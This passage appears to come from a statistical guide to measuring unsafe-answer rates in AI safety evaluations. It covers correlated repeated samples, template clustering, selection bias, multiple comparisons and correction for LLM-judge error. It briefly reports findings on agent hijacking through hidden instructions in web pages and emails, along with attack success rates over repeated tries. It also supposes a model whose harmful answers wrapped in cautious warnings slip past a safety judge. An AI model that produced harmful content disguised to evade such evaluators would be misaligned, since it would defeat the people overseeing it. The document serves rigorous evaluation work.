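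Low unsafe rates usually come with a higher ρ than that, since most prompts almost never get an unsafe answer. With ρ = 0.6, the developer's 6% rate has these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Correct standard error | If every answer counts as a separate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 600 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1.13 | 0.61 |
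| 10 | 3,000 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | – | 1.06 | 0 |

Asking these 300 prompts an unlimited number of times would give the same precision as asking 500 prompts once each (300/0.6). Miller advises against adding more repeats once the within-prompt variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-prompt variance. In this example, with five answers per prompt, the within-prompt part makes up only 12% of the remaining variance.

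Miller also describes removing the within-prompt part completely by reading the model's probability for each possible next token instead of sampling an answer. This works when one token determines the score, as in a multiple-choice test. A judge of harmful content needs the whole answer, so safety evaluators generally have to sample.

### Why 1,500 answers are not 1,500 prompts

Pooling all the answers and applying the binomial formula to them is an easy mistake. The formula assumes independent results, but five answers to a dangerous prompt tend to be unsafe together. The design effect is the factor by which this grouping raises the variance of an estimate. For groups of m results it is

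design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here the groups are prompts and m is the number of answers per prompt, but the same formula applies to groups of related prompts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where people from the same household or district also tend to give similar answers. It adds that using the average group size for m is a reasonable approximation when groups differ in size.

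For the developer, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6, or 3.4. Dividing 1,500 answers by 3.4 gives an effective sample size of 441, meaning the 1,500 answers are as informative as 441 independent ones. The pooled standard error is too small by a factor of √3.4, or 1.84, so a pooled "95%" interval would contain the true rate only about 71% of the time.

Pooling can also produce false claims of a reduction. Suppose the developer uses a different set of 300 prompts for each run, with five answers per prompt, and gets 180 unsafe answers before a change and 135 after it. The unsafe rate has fallen from 12% to 9%, and a test that treats the answers as independent gives p = 0.007. If ρ is 0.6 in both runs, the correct p-value is 0.15. With this design effect, about 29% of changes with no effect would be statistically significant in the pooled test at the 5% level.

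*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, reports this mistake in its own analysis. It treated 8,830 answers as independent, although the same 350 prompts recurred across eight model variants and three sets of instructions. The measured ρ was 0.171, but with about 25 answers per prompt, the design effect reached 5.15. The effective sample size was therefore about 1,716, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects kept their direction when the analysis compared results prompt by prompt, so in this case the mistake affected the stated precision.

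*Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models mention particular people, made the correction from the start. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258. With that many answers per prompt, even this modest correlation reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407.

Sometimes a published count doesn't show which unit it refers to. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported four cases in which the response was worse than a standard refusal. As a count of prompts, this is 4 out of 328, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2%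 (20 of 1,640). Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers, and none reported how strongly the results were correlated. Kaur recommends publishing the unit of the count, the number of answers per prompt and either ρ or the effective sample size.

When every answer is safe, pooling repeated answers can make the upper limit too low. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for 300 safe answers and 0.2% for 1,500, but the 0.2% limit is valid only if all 1,500 answers are independent. Suppose that 0.9% of prompts in the population always get an unsafe answer and the rest never do. A random set of 300 prompts would include none of the prompts that get unsafe answers about 7% of the time, and repeating the 300 prompts would then never reveal them. An all-safe result also cannot be used to estimate ρ, so without other evidence the developer should keep the 1% limit.

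### How to calculate the error correctly

To calculate the standard error correctly, the developer first averages the five labels for each prompt, which gives 300 scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The standard error is the standard deviation of these scores divided by √300. For the distribution at the start of this section, the standard deviation is 19.6 points and the standard error is 1.13 points. The developer does not need to know ρ, because the spread of the prompt averages already includes both kinds of variance in the right proportions.

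A bootstrap gives nearly the same result if it resamples whole prompts. It draws 300 prompts with replacement and keeps all five answers to each. Resampling individual answers repeats the pooling error, and *Who Gets Named* reports that doing so understated the width of some of its intervals by roughly a third.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used the whole-prompt method to compare four versions of a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They collected eight answers from each version to 200 harmful prompts, averaged each version's labels for each prompt, and resampled the prompts 5,000 times, keeping all four versions' answers to a prompt together. Their own safety training lowered the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points for the reduction. These intervals apply only to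 the particular trained models, because resampling prompts can't measure how much the results might change if a model were trained again with a different random seed.

Both methods need a fair number of prompts with unsafe answers, and both give an interval of zero width when there are none. A quick alternative is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. With an unsafe rate of 6% and an effective sample size of 441, the interval is 4.1% to 8.6%, compared with 3.8% to 9.3% for one answer per prompt. Kaur considers this kind of substitution a rough approximation and, for correlated answers, prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own unsafe probability drawn from a Beta distribution.

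The developer needs ρ itself for planning the next evaluation. If u of a prompt's K answers are unsafe, an unbiased estimate of its within-prompt variance is

u(K − u)/(K(K − 1))

The within-prompt variance averages 0.0227 over the 300 prompts. The variance of the prompt averages is 0.0384, which includes one-fifth of the within-prompt variance, or 0.0045. Subtracting that leaves a between-prompt variance of 0.0339. Dividing the between-prompt variance by the total variance, 0.0339 + 0.0227, gives ρ = 0.60.

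The subtraction matters when K is small. Wang tested it with pairs of models on 500 mathematics problems, using five answers per problem. Without the subtraction, the estimates of the variance between problems were off by about 70%, even in simulated tests with 2,000 problems. Adding problems doesn't reduce this error, because every problem has the same bias.

### How often the label changes

Larsen tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on the 876 harmful prompts, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) across the 20 settings.

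Some of those changes come from mixing temperatures. The next table shows the percentage of prompts whose label changed across the five seeds with the temperature held fixed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

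Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Across all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the figure fell to 17.8% if partial answers counted as unsafe and 11.4% if they counted as safe. The changes were concentrated in ambiguous requests. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

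Even at temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B produced five identical answers for only 17.6% of prompts. The judge sometimes gave different labels to identical answers, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 prompts whose label changed at that temperature.

Larsen's conclusion that single-answer safety tests are unreliable holds for individual prompts. If a developer wants to check whether each jailbreak on a list is still blocked, a single safe answer is weak evidence. The average unsafe rate is much more stable, because some answers change from safe to unsafe while others change from unsafe to safe, and these changes largely cancel out.

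In the running example, if the developer ran the 300 prompts twice, with one answer each time, about 14 prompts would change label between the runs. Roughly 7 of the 18 prompts that first got unsafe answers would get safe ones the second time, and about 7 others would go from safe to unsafe. The total number of unsafe answers would typically change by 3 or 4, which would move the unsafe rate by a little over one percentage point.

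Larsen's figures imply that the unsafe rate on 876 prompts would have had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point from seed to seed, even if every label change at temperature 1.0 had been between safe and unsafe. The flip rate, which is the percentage of prompts that change label, grows with the number of answers per prompt because each new answer is another chance to differ. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of seeds therefore aren't comparable.

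Having a judge label the same answer repeatedly tests the judge's consistency, but it doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way again. Latif and colleagues had their judge label one set of saved answers five times, and the verdicts were unanimous in 98.7% of cases. Repeated verdicts are also not independent evidence about an answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from language models on a set of answers to verify. The correlation among the ratings (ρ) was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten of them were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so with a ρ of 0.5, even a thousand ratings of an answer would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

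### Repeats help more when both models answer the same prompts

For a single unsafe rate, five answers per prompt reduced the developer's standard error by less than a fifth. They help much more in a paired comparison, because pairing already removes the part of the between-prompt variance that the two models share. The variance of the difference is

(variance of (x_A − x_B) + (within_A + within_B)/K)/n

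where x_A and x_B are the two models' unsafe probabilities for the same prompt, and within_A and within_B are their within-prompt variances. The first term is small if the models are similar, so the random draw of the answers causes most of the uncertainty, and that is the part that repeats reduce.

The paired results from the previous section had 22 prompts that were unsafe only before the change and 4 that were unsafe only after it. If ρ is 0.6 for both models, the standard errors for the 6-point reduction, in percentage points, are:

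| | 1 answer per prompt | 5 answers per prompt | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 2.32 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| Same prompts | 1.66 | 1.02 | 0.78 |

The design effect for a single rate is therefore the wrong correction for a paired comparison. *Who Gets Named* notes that using the same prompts for every model makes its comparisons between models more precise, so a correction for grouping would widen the intervals when it should narrow them. The paper instead kept the model labels fixed, shuffled the outcomes within each prompt, and tested whether the real difference stood out from the shuffled differences.

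Wang measured data noise (the between-prompt part) and prediction noise (the within-prompt part) in more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger. On the 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise, and about one-sixth of it for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point.

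Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The last column gives how far apart two models must score for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
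| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the detectable difference by about a quarter. Together they reduce it by about two-thirds or more, because each removes a source of noise that the other doesn't.

These figures come from tests that score whether answers are correct, and Wang cautions that the pattern may not carry over to other kinds of evaluation. Safety training can change which prompts a model fails on. When it does, x_A and x_B differ a lot from prompt to prompt, and repeats help less. An evaluator can check how much repeats would help by estimating the two variances from a small trial with several answers per prompt.

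With enough repeats on the same prompts, a developer could show that a fall in the unsafe rate from 12% to 11.8% is statistically significant, but that wouldn't show that the reduction is large enough to matter.

### Setting the temperature to 0

A developer might try to avoid within-prompt variation by testing at temperature 0. If the model then gave the same answer to a prompt every time, ρ would be 1, all the variance would lie between prompts, and repeats would not reduce the standard error. With 300 prompts and a 6% unsafe rate, the standard error would be 1.37 points, the same as from one answer per prompt at any other temperature with that unsafe rate.

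Wang observed this shift on CRUXEval, a test of how well models predict what a piece of code does. Most of the noise in paired comparisons was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2. The total was about the same, so lowering the temperature had replaced noise that averaging could remove with data noise that would remain after averaging.

Temperature 0 doesn't reliably make results repeatable. Latif and colleagues first compared their models twice at temperature 0, with one answer per prompt and the same recorded settings. A version they trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had an unsafe rate 3.0 points above the original model's in one run and 5.5 points below it in the other. At most 1 in 100 answers was identical in both runs. They then used eight answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and found a difference of −0.2 points between this version and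 the original, with an interval of −1.9 to 1.6. Either run at temperature 0 alone could have led to a mistaken claim about this version.

More data also can't make up for testing at a temperature that users don't encounter. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates sources of error by whether more data reduces them. Averaging reduces the error from the choice of prompts, their wording and the random draw of answers, but not the effect of choosing a particular temperature or scoring method. Evaluators should therefore test several temperatures and scoring methods and report how much the result changes.

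### Reporting only the spread across seeds

Evaluators also commonly run the whole test several times and report the average with the standard deviation across runs. All the runs use the same prompts, so this standard deviation reflects only the within-prompt variance.

In the running example, the unsafe rates from separate runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.87 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.39 points for the average of five runs. This standard error applies to claims about these exact 300 prompts. For claims about the wider population of prompts, the standard error is 1.13 points, nearly three times as large.

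*TriggerBench* (2026), which tests whether models remember to act on earlier instructions, ran 260 prompts three times and got scores of 59.6%, 60.4% and 61.5%. It reports the result as 60.5 ± 1.0% and concludes that the evaluation is robust to the randomness of sampling. The figures support that narrow conclusion, but ±1.0 would be badly misleading as a margin of error for the model's ability. The standard error over similar prompts is about 2.9 points, even if all 260 prompts are independent. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for using confidence intervals that include only the variation between repeated runs.

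The spread across a few runs is also an inefficient way to measure within-prompt variance. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions. An evaluator who has saved the labels for each prompt should use them, even when they care only about those exact prompts.

### Average, majority and at-least-once rates

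Several answers per prompt also make it possible to report different rates, and papers often call all of them the "attack success rate". The developer's 1,500 labels give three:

- The average rate is the share of all answers that are unsafe: 90 of 1,500, or 6%.
- The majority rate is the share of prompts with mostly unsafe answers: 16 of 300, or 5.3%.
- The at-least-once rate is the share of prompts with one or more unsafe answers in five tries: 36 of 300, or 12%.

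The average rate describes the risk from someone who asks once, while the at-least-once rate is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. NIST studied agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a web page or an email take over an AI agent, and concluded that testing attacks over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average attack success rate in these tests rose from 57% to 80% with repeated attempts.

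The majority rate can greatly understate risk. A model with a 40% chance of an unsafe answer to every prompt would have a majority rate close to zero, given enough repeats. Larsen uses majority labels to judge how many answers a safety test needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts, three answers matched it for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. When the temperature was fixed, one answer matched the majority label of five for 98.7% of prompts at 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures measure how well a few answers classify each prompt, not how precisely they estimate the unsafe rate. They also make larger samples look better than they are, because the answers being checked help determine the majority label.

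The at-least-once rate rises with the number of tries. For a prompt with unsafe probability x, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − x)^K. Over a whole test set, the increase depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. If the values of x follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, a formula in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives the share of prompts with no unsafe answer in K tries. For whole numbers of tries it is the product

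b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + K − 1)/(a + b + K − 1)

Each factor is closer to 1 than the one before, because a prompt that has already produced several safe answers is probably one of the less dangerous ones. An average unsafe rate of 6% with ρ = 0.6 corresponds to a = 0.04 and b = 0.627. The middle column below uses these values, and the other two show the extremes for the same average rate.

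| Tries per prompt | Every prompt equally risky (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.6 | Same label every time (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| 5 | 27% | 11% | 6% |
| 10 | 46% | 14% | 6% |
| 50 | 95% | 19% | 6% |

Rates with different K therefore can't be compared directly. Before the safety change, the developer had an unsafe rate of 12% with one answer per prompt. After it, 12% of prompts had at least one unsafe answer in five tries. Someone comparing the two figures would conclude that nothing had changed, although the average unsafe rate had halved.

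Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of this kind between two attack methods. One method's 89% success rate counted a prompt as a success if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the other's 31% was based on a single answer per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries.

Two at-least-once rates may not be comparable even if they use the same K. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 models, under each of 49 settings for temperature and related options. The average rate of harmful answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to produce a harmful answer on any one try, but they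 also raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough over 49 tries. A developer could therefore reduce the at-least-once rate by lowering the temperature, with no change in the average.

For a confidence interval around an at-least-once rate, the sample size is the number of prompts, because each prompt contributes one yes-or-no result. Trying each prompt more times changes the rate but not the sample size. The developer's result of 36 out of 300 prompts has a Wilson interval of 8.8% to 16.2%.

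If two reports used different numbers of tries per prompt, the at-least-once rate from the report with more tries can often be recalculated for the smaller number, provided that report includes the number of unsafe answers for each prompt. If u of a prompt's five answers are unsafe, a random pair of them contains at least one unsafe answer with probability 1 − (5 − u)(4 − u)/20. Averaging this probability over the developer's 300 prompts gives an at-least-once rate of 8.3% for two tries, which is comparable with the rate from a report that sampled two answers per prompt at the same settings.

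## When do separated intervals mislead?

Suppose the developer finds 36 unsafe answers out of 300 before a safety change and 12 out of 300 after it. The Wilson intervals do not overlap, and the two-proportion test gives p = 0.0003. This is strong evidence that the unsafe rate fell if the prompts are independent, the labels are correct and the developer planned this one comparison in advance. If any of these conditions fails, a model that is no safer than before can produce similar results.

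### Prompts from the same family

Testers often create a family of related prompts by varying the details of one template, so a few dangerous templates can determine the whole result.

Suppose each run uses 30 templates with 10 variants each, and the second run uses new templates. Before the change, three templates get unsafe answers to all 10 variants and six others get one unsafe answer each, for a total of 36 out of 300. After it, one template gets 10 unsafe answers and two others get one each, for a total of 12. Most of the drop comes from having one template with all unsafe answers instead of three, and chance could easily produce that difference.

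Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data. For each family, the analyst takes the number of unsafe answers and subtracts the number expected at the overall rate. The standard error is then

√(sum over families of (observed − expected)²)/n

In the first run, the expected number is 1.2 per template, and the standard error rises from 1.9 to 5.4 percentage points. In the second run, the standard error rises from 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The p-value for the difference rises from 0.0003 to 0.21.

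Miller measured the size of this correction on tests of Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. At a ratio of 3.05, an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true score only about 48% of the time.

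The same calculation works for paired comparisons, using the prompt-by-prompt differences. Suppose both models answer the same 300 prompts, and the change makes the responses to all 20 prompts from two templates safe but affects nothing else. The number of unsafe responses falls from 36 to 16, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.000002. The clustered p-value is 0.14, because only two of the 30 templates improved. The developer has good evidence that the change fixed those two templates, but little evidence about other kinds of request.

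Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how badly ordinary intervals fail when the problems come from few families. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates, and repeatedly drew 100 problems from a large pool that a small model had answered, varying only the number of templates.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
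|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the actual spread of the scores more than tripled. With 10 templates, a nominal 95% interval contained the true rate about half the time.

The last column uses a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates. It helps a lot, but 10 templates can't represent the full range of templates the test might have included. Qiu also drew 40 tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. When the 40 tasks came from two repositories, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 53%. When they came from one, it was 0%, because there were no other repositories to resample.

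Pilot data can supply the missing information. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation ρ from 15 other maths questions and their templates, and got 0.74. The design effect for 10 variants per template is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the ordinary interval has to be √7.66, or about 2.8, times as wide. Widening the interval raised coverage from about half to 93%. On SWE-bench, where earlier systems' results served as the pilot, the same method gave coverage of 94% to 95%, even with a single repository.

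Qiu suggests a pilot with at least 15 sources and several problems from each. With six sources, the predicted spread of the scores could be 38% too low or 20% too high. A value of ρ from one model may not suit another. The method also did not work for the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, where coverage was only 76% with 10 templates, so evaluators who report at-least-once rates can't assume this correction is enough.

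Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian group model instead. It gives each family its own unsafe rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate, and estimates both the overall rate and how much the families differ. In their simulations of small datasets, intervals based on clustered standard errors still had too little coverage, and only the group model came close to the stated level at every dataset size. The comparison favours the group model because the simulated data followed that same model. With one or two families, the data contain almost no information about differences between families, so the result depends mainly on the prior.

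Results on prompts that share a template can be only weakly correlated. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a capability test with 136 families of four prompts, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, all the failures were on a single prompt. In SWE-bench, differences between repositories accounted for a median of only 3.4% of the variance. Evaluators should therefore estimate ρ for their own test.

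Changes in the mix of prompts can also look like a family effect. Qiu grouped MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by subject and difficulty, and the design effect seemed to predict the extra variance well. But the extra variance disappeared when every draw contained the same mix. A developer who needs new prompts for the second run should keep the share of each harm category and difficulty level the same as in the first.

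### Prompts chosen because the old model failed them

Developers often build test sets from a model's past failures, since a prompt that always gets a safe answer shows little. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a 30% chance of getting an unsafe answer. The developer tries each prompt once and keeps the roughly 300 that get one. The old model's recorded unsafe rate on these prompts is 100%. If the developer sends them to the same model again, only about 90 get an unsafe answer, because each still has a 30% chance. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean.

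The effect is harder to spot when such prompts make up only part of the set. Suppose the model previously gave unsafe answers to 36 of the 300 test prompts, has a 30% chance of doing so again on each, and always answers the other 264 safely. The recorded baseline is 36 unsafe answers, or 12%. A second run of the unchanged model gives about 11, or 3.7%. In about 98% of such reruns, the new interval would lie entirely below the old one.

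To remove this error, the developer has to discard the answers used to choose the prompts and collect new answers from both models. But the comparison can still be unfair. For example, two models might each always fail 100 of 1,000 prompts, with 40 failures in common. On the 100 prompts that the first model fails, its unsafe rate is 100% and the second model's is 40%, however often the developer repeats the test, even though both models have a rate of 10% on the full 1,000 prompts.

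OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a set of this kind, built around cases that "our existing models" did not yet handle well. If OpenAI chose the prompts partly because GPT-5.4 failed on them, the set is harder for GPT-5.4 than for an equally safe new model. OpenAI also tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5* that this should give any new model a small advantage.

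A better test set is chosen without regard to how either model performs, for example by randomly sampling real conversations. OpenAI also did this, using recent conversations with GPT-5.4. It had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each and estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might break OpenAI's harassment policy. It also had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own final answers, and the rates differed from those in the original conversations. Because the model was the same, that difference measures the method's bias. Any developer can run the same check by putting the unchanged model through the whole procedure twice.

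### Many comparisons, and the best of several results

If a developer tests ten harm categories at the 5% level and the safety change does nothing, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, assuming the categories are independent. The chance of at least one false reduction is lower, at 22%, because some of the false alarms are increases. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 has nine categories, so under the same assumptions, comparing two equally safe models has a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

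Requiring separated intervals is a stricter standard, but false reductions can still appear when a test makes many comparisons. A test with 16 policy areas in seven languages has 112 combinations. With equal standard errors, there is about a 27% chance that at least one of them shows a false reduction with separated intervals.

Holm's correction (1979) keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05/10 to count as significant, the next at most 0.05/9, then 0.05/8 and so on. The developer stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that result and all the later ones as not significant.

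For example, suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.002, 0.0052, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. The first is below 0.005 and the second is below 0.0056, so both remain significant. The third is above 0.0063, so it and the next two are not significant, although all three are below 0.05. With the simpler Bonferroni correction, which uses 0.005 for every comparison, only the first would remain significant.

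Neither correction works if the developer leaves out some comparisons. The developer should therefore report every category tested, or name one main result, such as the overall unsafe rate, before the test.

Choosing the best of several checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) creates a related error. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true unsafe rate of 12%, and the developer tests each on its own 300 prompts. The lowest observed rate will be about 9.1% on average, because the lowest of ten results averages 1.54 standard errors below the true rate. At least one checkpoint will look significantly safer than an equally unsafe baseline about 14% of the time.

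The expected gain from choosing the best result grows with the number of attempts and the noise in the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies this to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes, where Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch. With one language model as the judge, publishing the best of 27 equally good variants would raise the rating by about 56 points on the sample studied. Averaging over three judges and five prompt wordings reduced this to 32. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring its unsafe rate on another removes this bias.

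Even when nobody selected the checkpoint, intervals over prompts leave out the variation between training runs. That variation matters for a claim about the training method, but not for a claim about one particular model. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compares training data for retrieval models using 15,000 test queries. In one comparison, the difference between two training sets was −2.2, −0.3 and +1.4 points with three seeds, although the interval within a single run was narrow. For the developer's original result of 36 and 18, suppose the new model's unsafe rate would vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error for the effect of the training method then rises from 2.3 to 3.1 points, and the p-value rises from 0.01 to about 0.05.

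Stopping an evaluation as soon as the result looks good can also mislead a developer. If they test after every 60 prompts per model and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, they have five chances of a false alarm by 300 prompts. The false-alarm rate is then about 14%, and each further test raises it more. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts in advance. If early stopping is important, the developer can plan the five tests and use a threshold of about 0.016 for each, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

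### A judge that misses more of the new model's unsafe answers

A judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe. If the true unsafe rate is p, the average reported rate is

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, its errors can shrink a real reduction but can't create a false one. The reported difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, that factor is 0.88, so a real fall from 12% to 6% appears as a fall from 12.6% to 7.3%.

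The danger comes when the judge finds one model harder to read. Suppose safety training teaches the model to surround harmful details with warnings and a careful tone, but it gives harmful answers as often as before. The judge still labels 2% of safe answers unsafe, but its sensitivity drops from 90% to 50% on the new style. With a true unsafe rate of 12% both times, the reported rates are

before: 0.90 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 12.6%

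after: 0.50 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

More data makes this worse. With 300 different prompts per run, the developer would find a significant "reduction" about half the time. With 1,000 prompts, that would happen about 95% of the time. Typical intervals for the two runs would then be 10.7% to 14.8% and 6.3% to 9.6%.

Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, an error they seldom made with other models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compares two widely used safety judges on 25 models and 300 prompts, and finds that their disagreement depends heavily on the model and the attack, enough to change rankings. Measured rates can be misleading even when a judge is equally accurate on both systems. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems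 both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

Judge error can also make a model look worse. GPT-5.5's unsafe rate in the "hate" category was 13.2%, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

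Solving the first equation for p gives a correction:

p = (reported rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges. For the new model, (7.8% − 2%)/0.48 recovers the true rate of 12%. People have to label some of the answers, called a calibration set, to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

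The calibration set must include answers from both models. If the developer assumes the old sensitivity of 90% still applies, the corrected rate for the new model is 6.5%, which makes the false reduction larger than with no correction.

Fiedler (2026) gives an example from real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another, but the judge's raw labels made it look 12.7 points less accurate, with an interval of −17.3 to −7.9. Correcting both models with shared error rates changed the estimated difference to −33.0 points. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave −0.2 points, but the interval of −63.5 to +52.8 was too wide to be useful because the judge was close to guessing on one of the models, which made the denominator of the correction close to zero.

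A method called PPI++ did better: it got the direction right, although its estimate of 14.9 points was too high. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to reduce noise, so a poor judge has little influence. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when these rates are low or differ between models.

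The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes it. Write r for the reported rate, s for the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ truly unsafe answers, and t for the specificity, estimated from m₀ truly safe ones. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is

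√(r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² t(1 − t)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁)/(s + t − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 36 of 300 answers. When people checked it on 100 unsafe and 100 safe answers, it correctly classified 90% of the unsafe ones (its sensitivity) and 98% of the safe ones (its specificity). The corrected unsafe rate is 11.4%, with an interval of 6.3% to 16.4%. The correction raises the standard error from 1.9 to 2.6 points. Almost all the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most of the answers are safe and even a few false alarms among them matter. A rule in the same paper implies that the developer should label about three safe answers for every unsafe one.

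In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, this interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The interval that ignored judge error almost never did, except where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out. The method assumes that the judge behaves the same way on the calibration set and the test set, so a developer comparing two models needs a calibration set for each.

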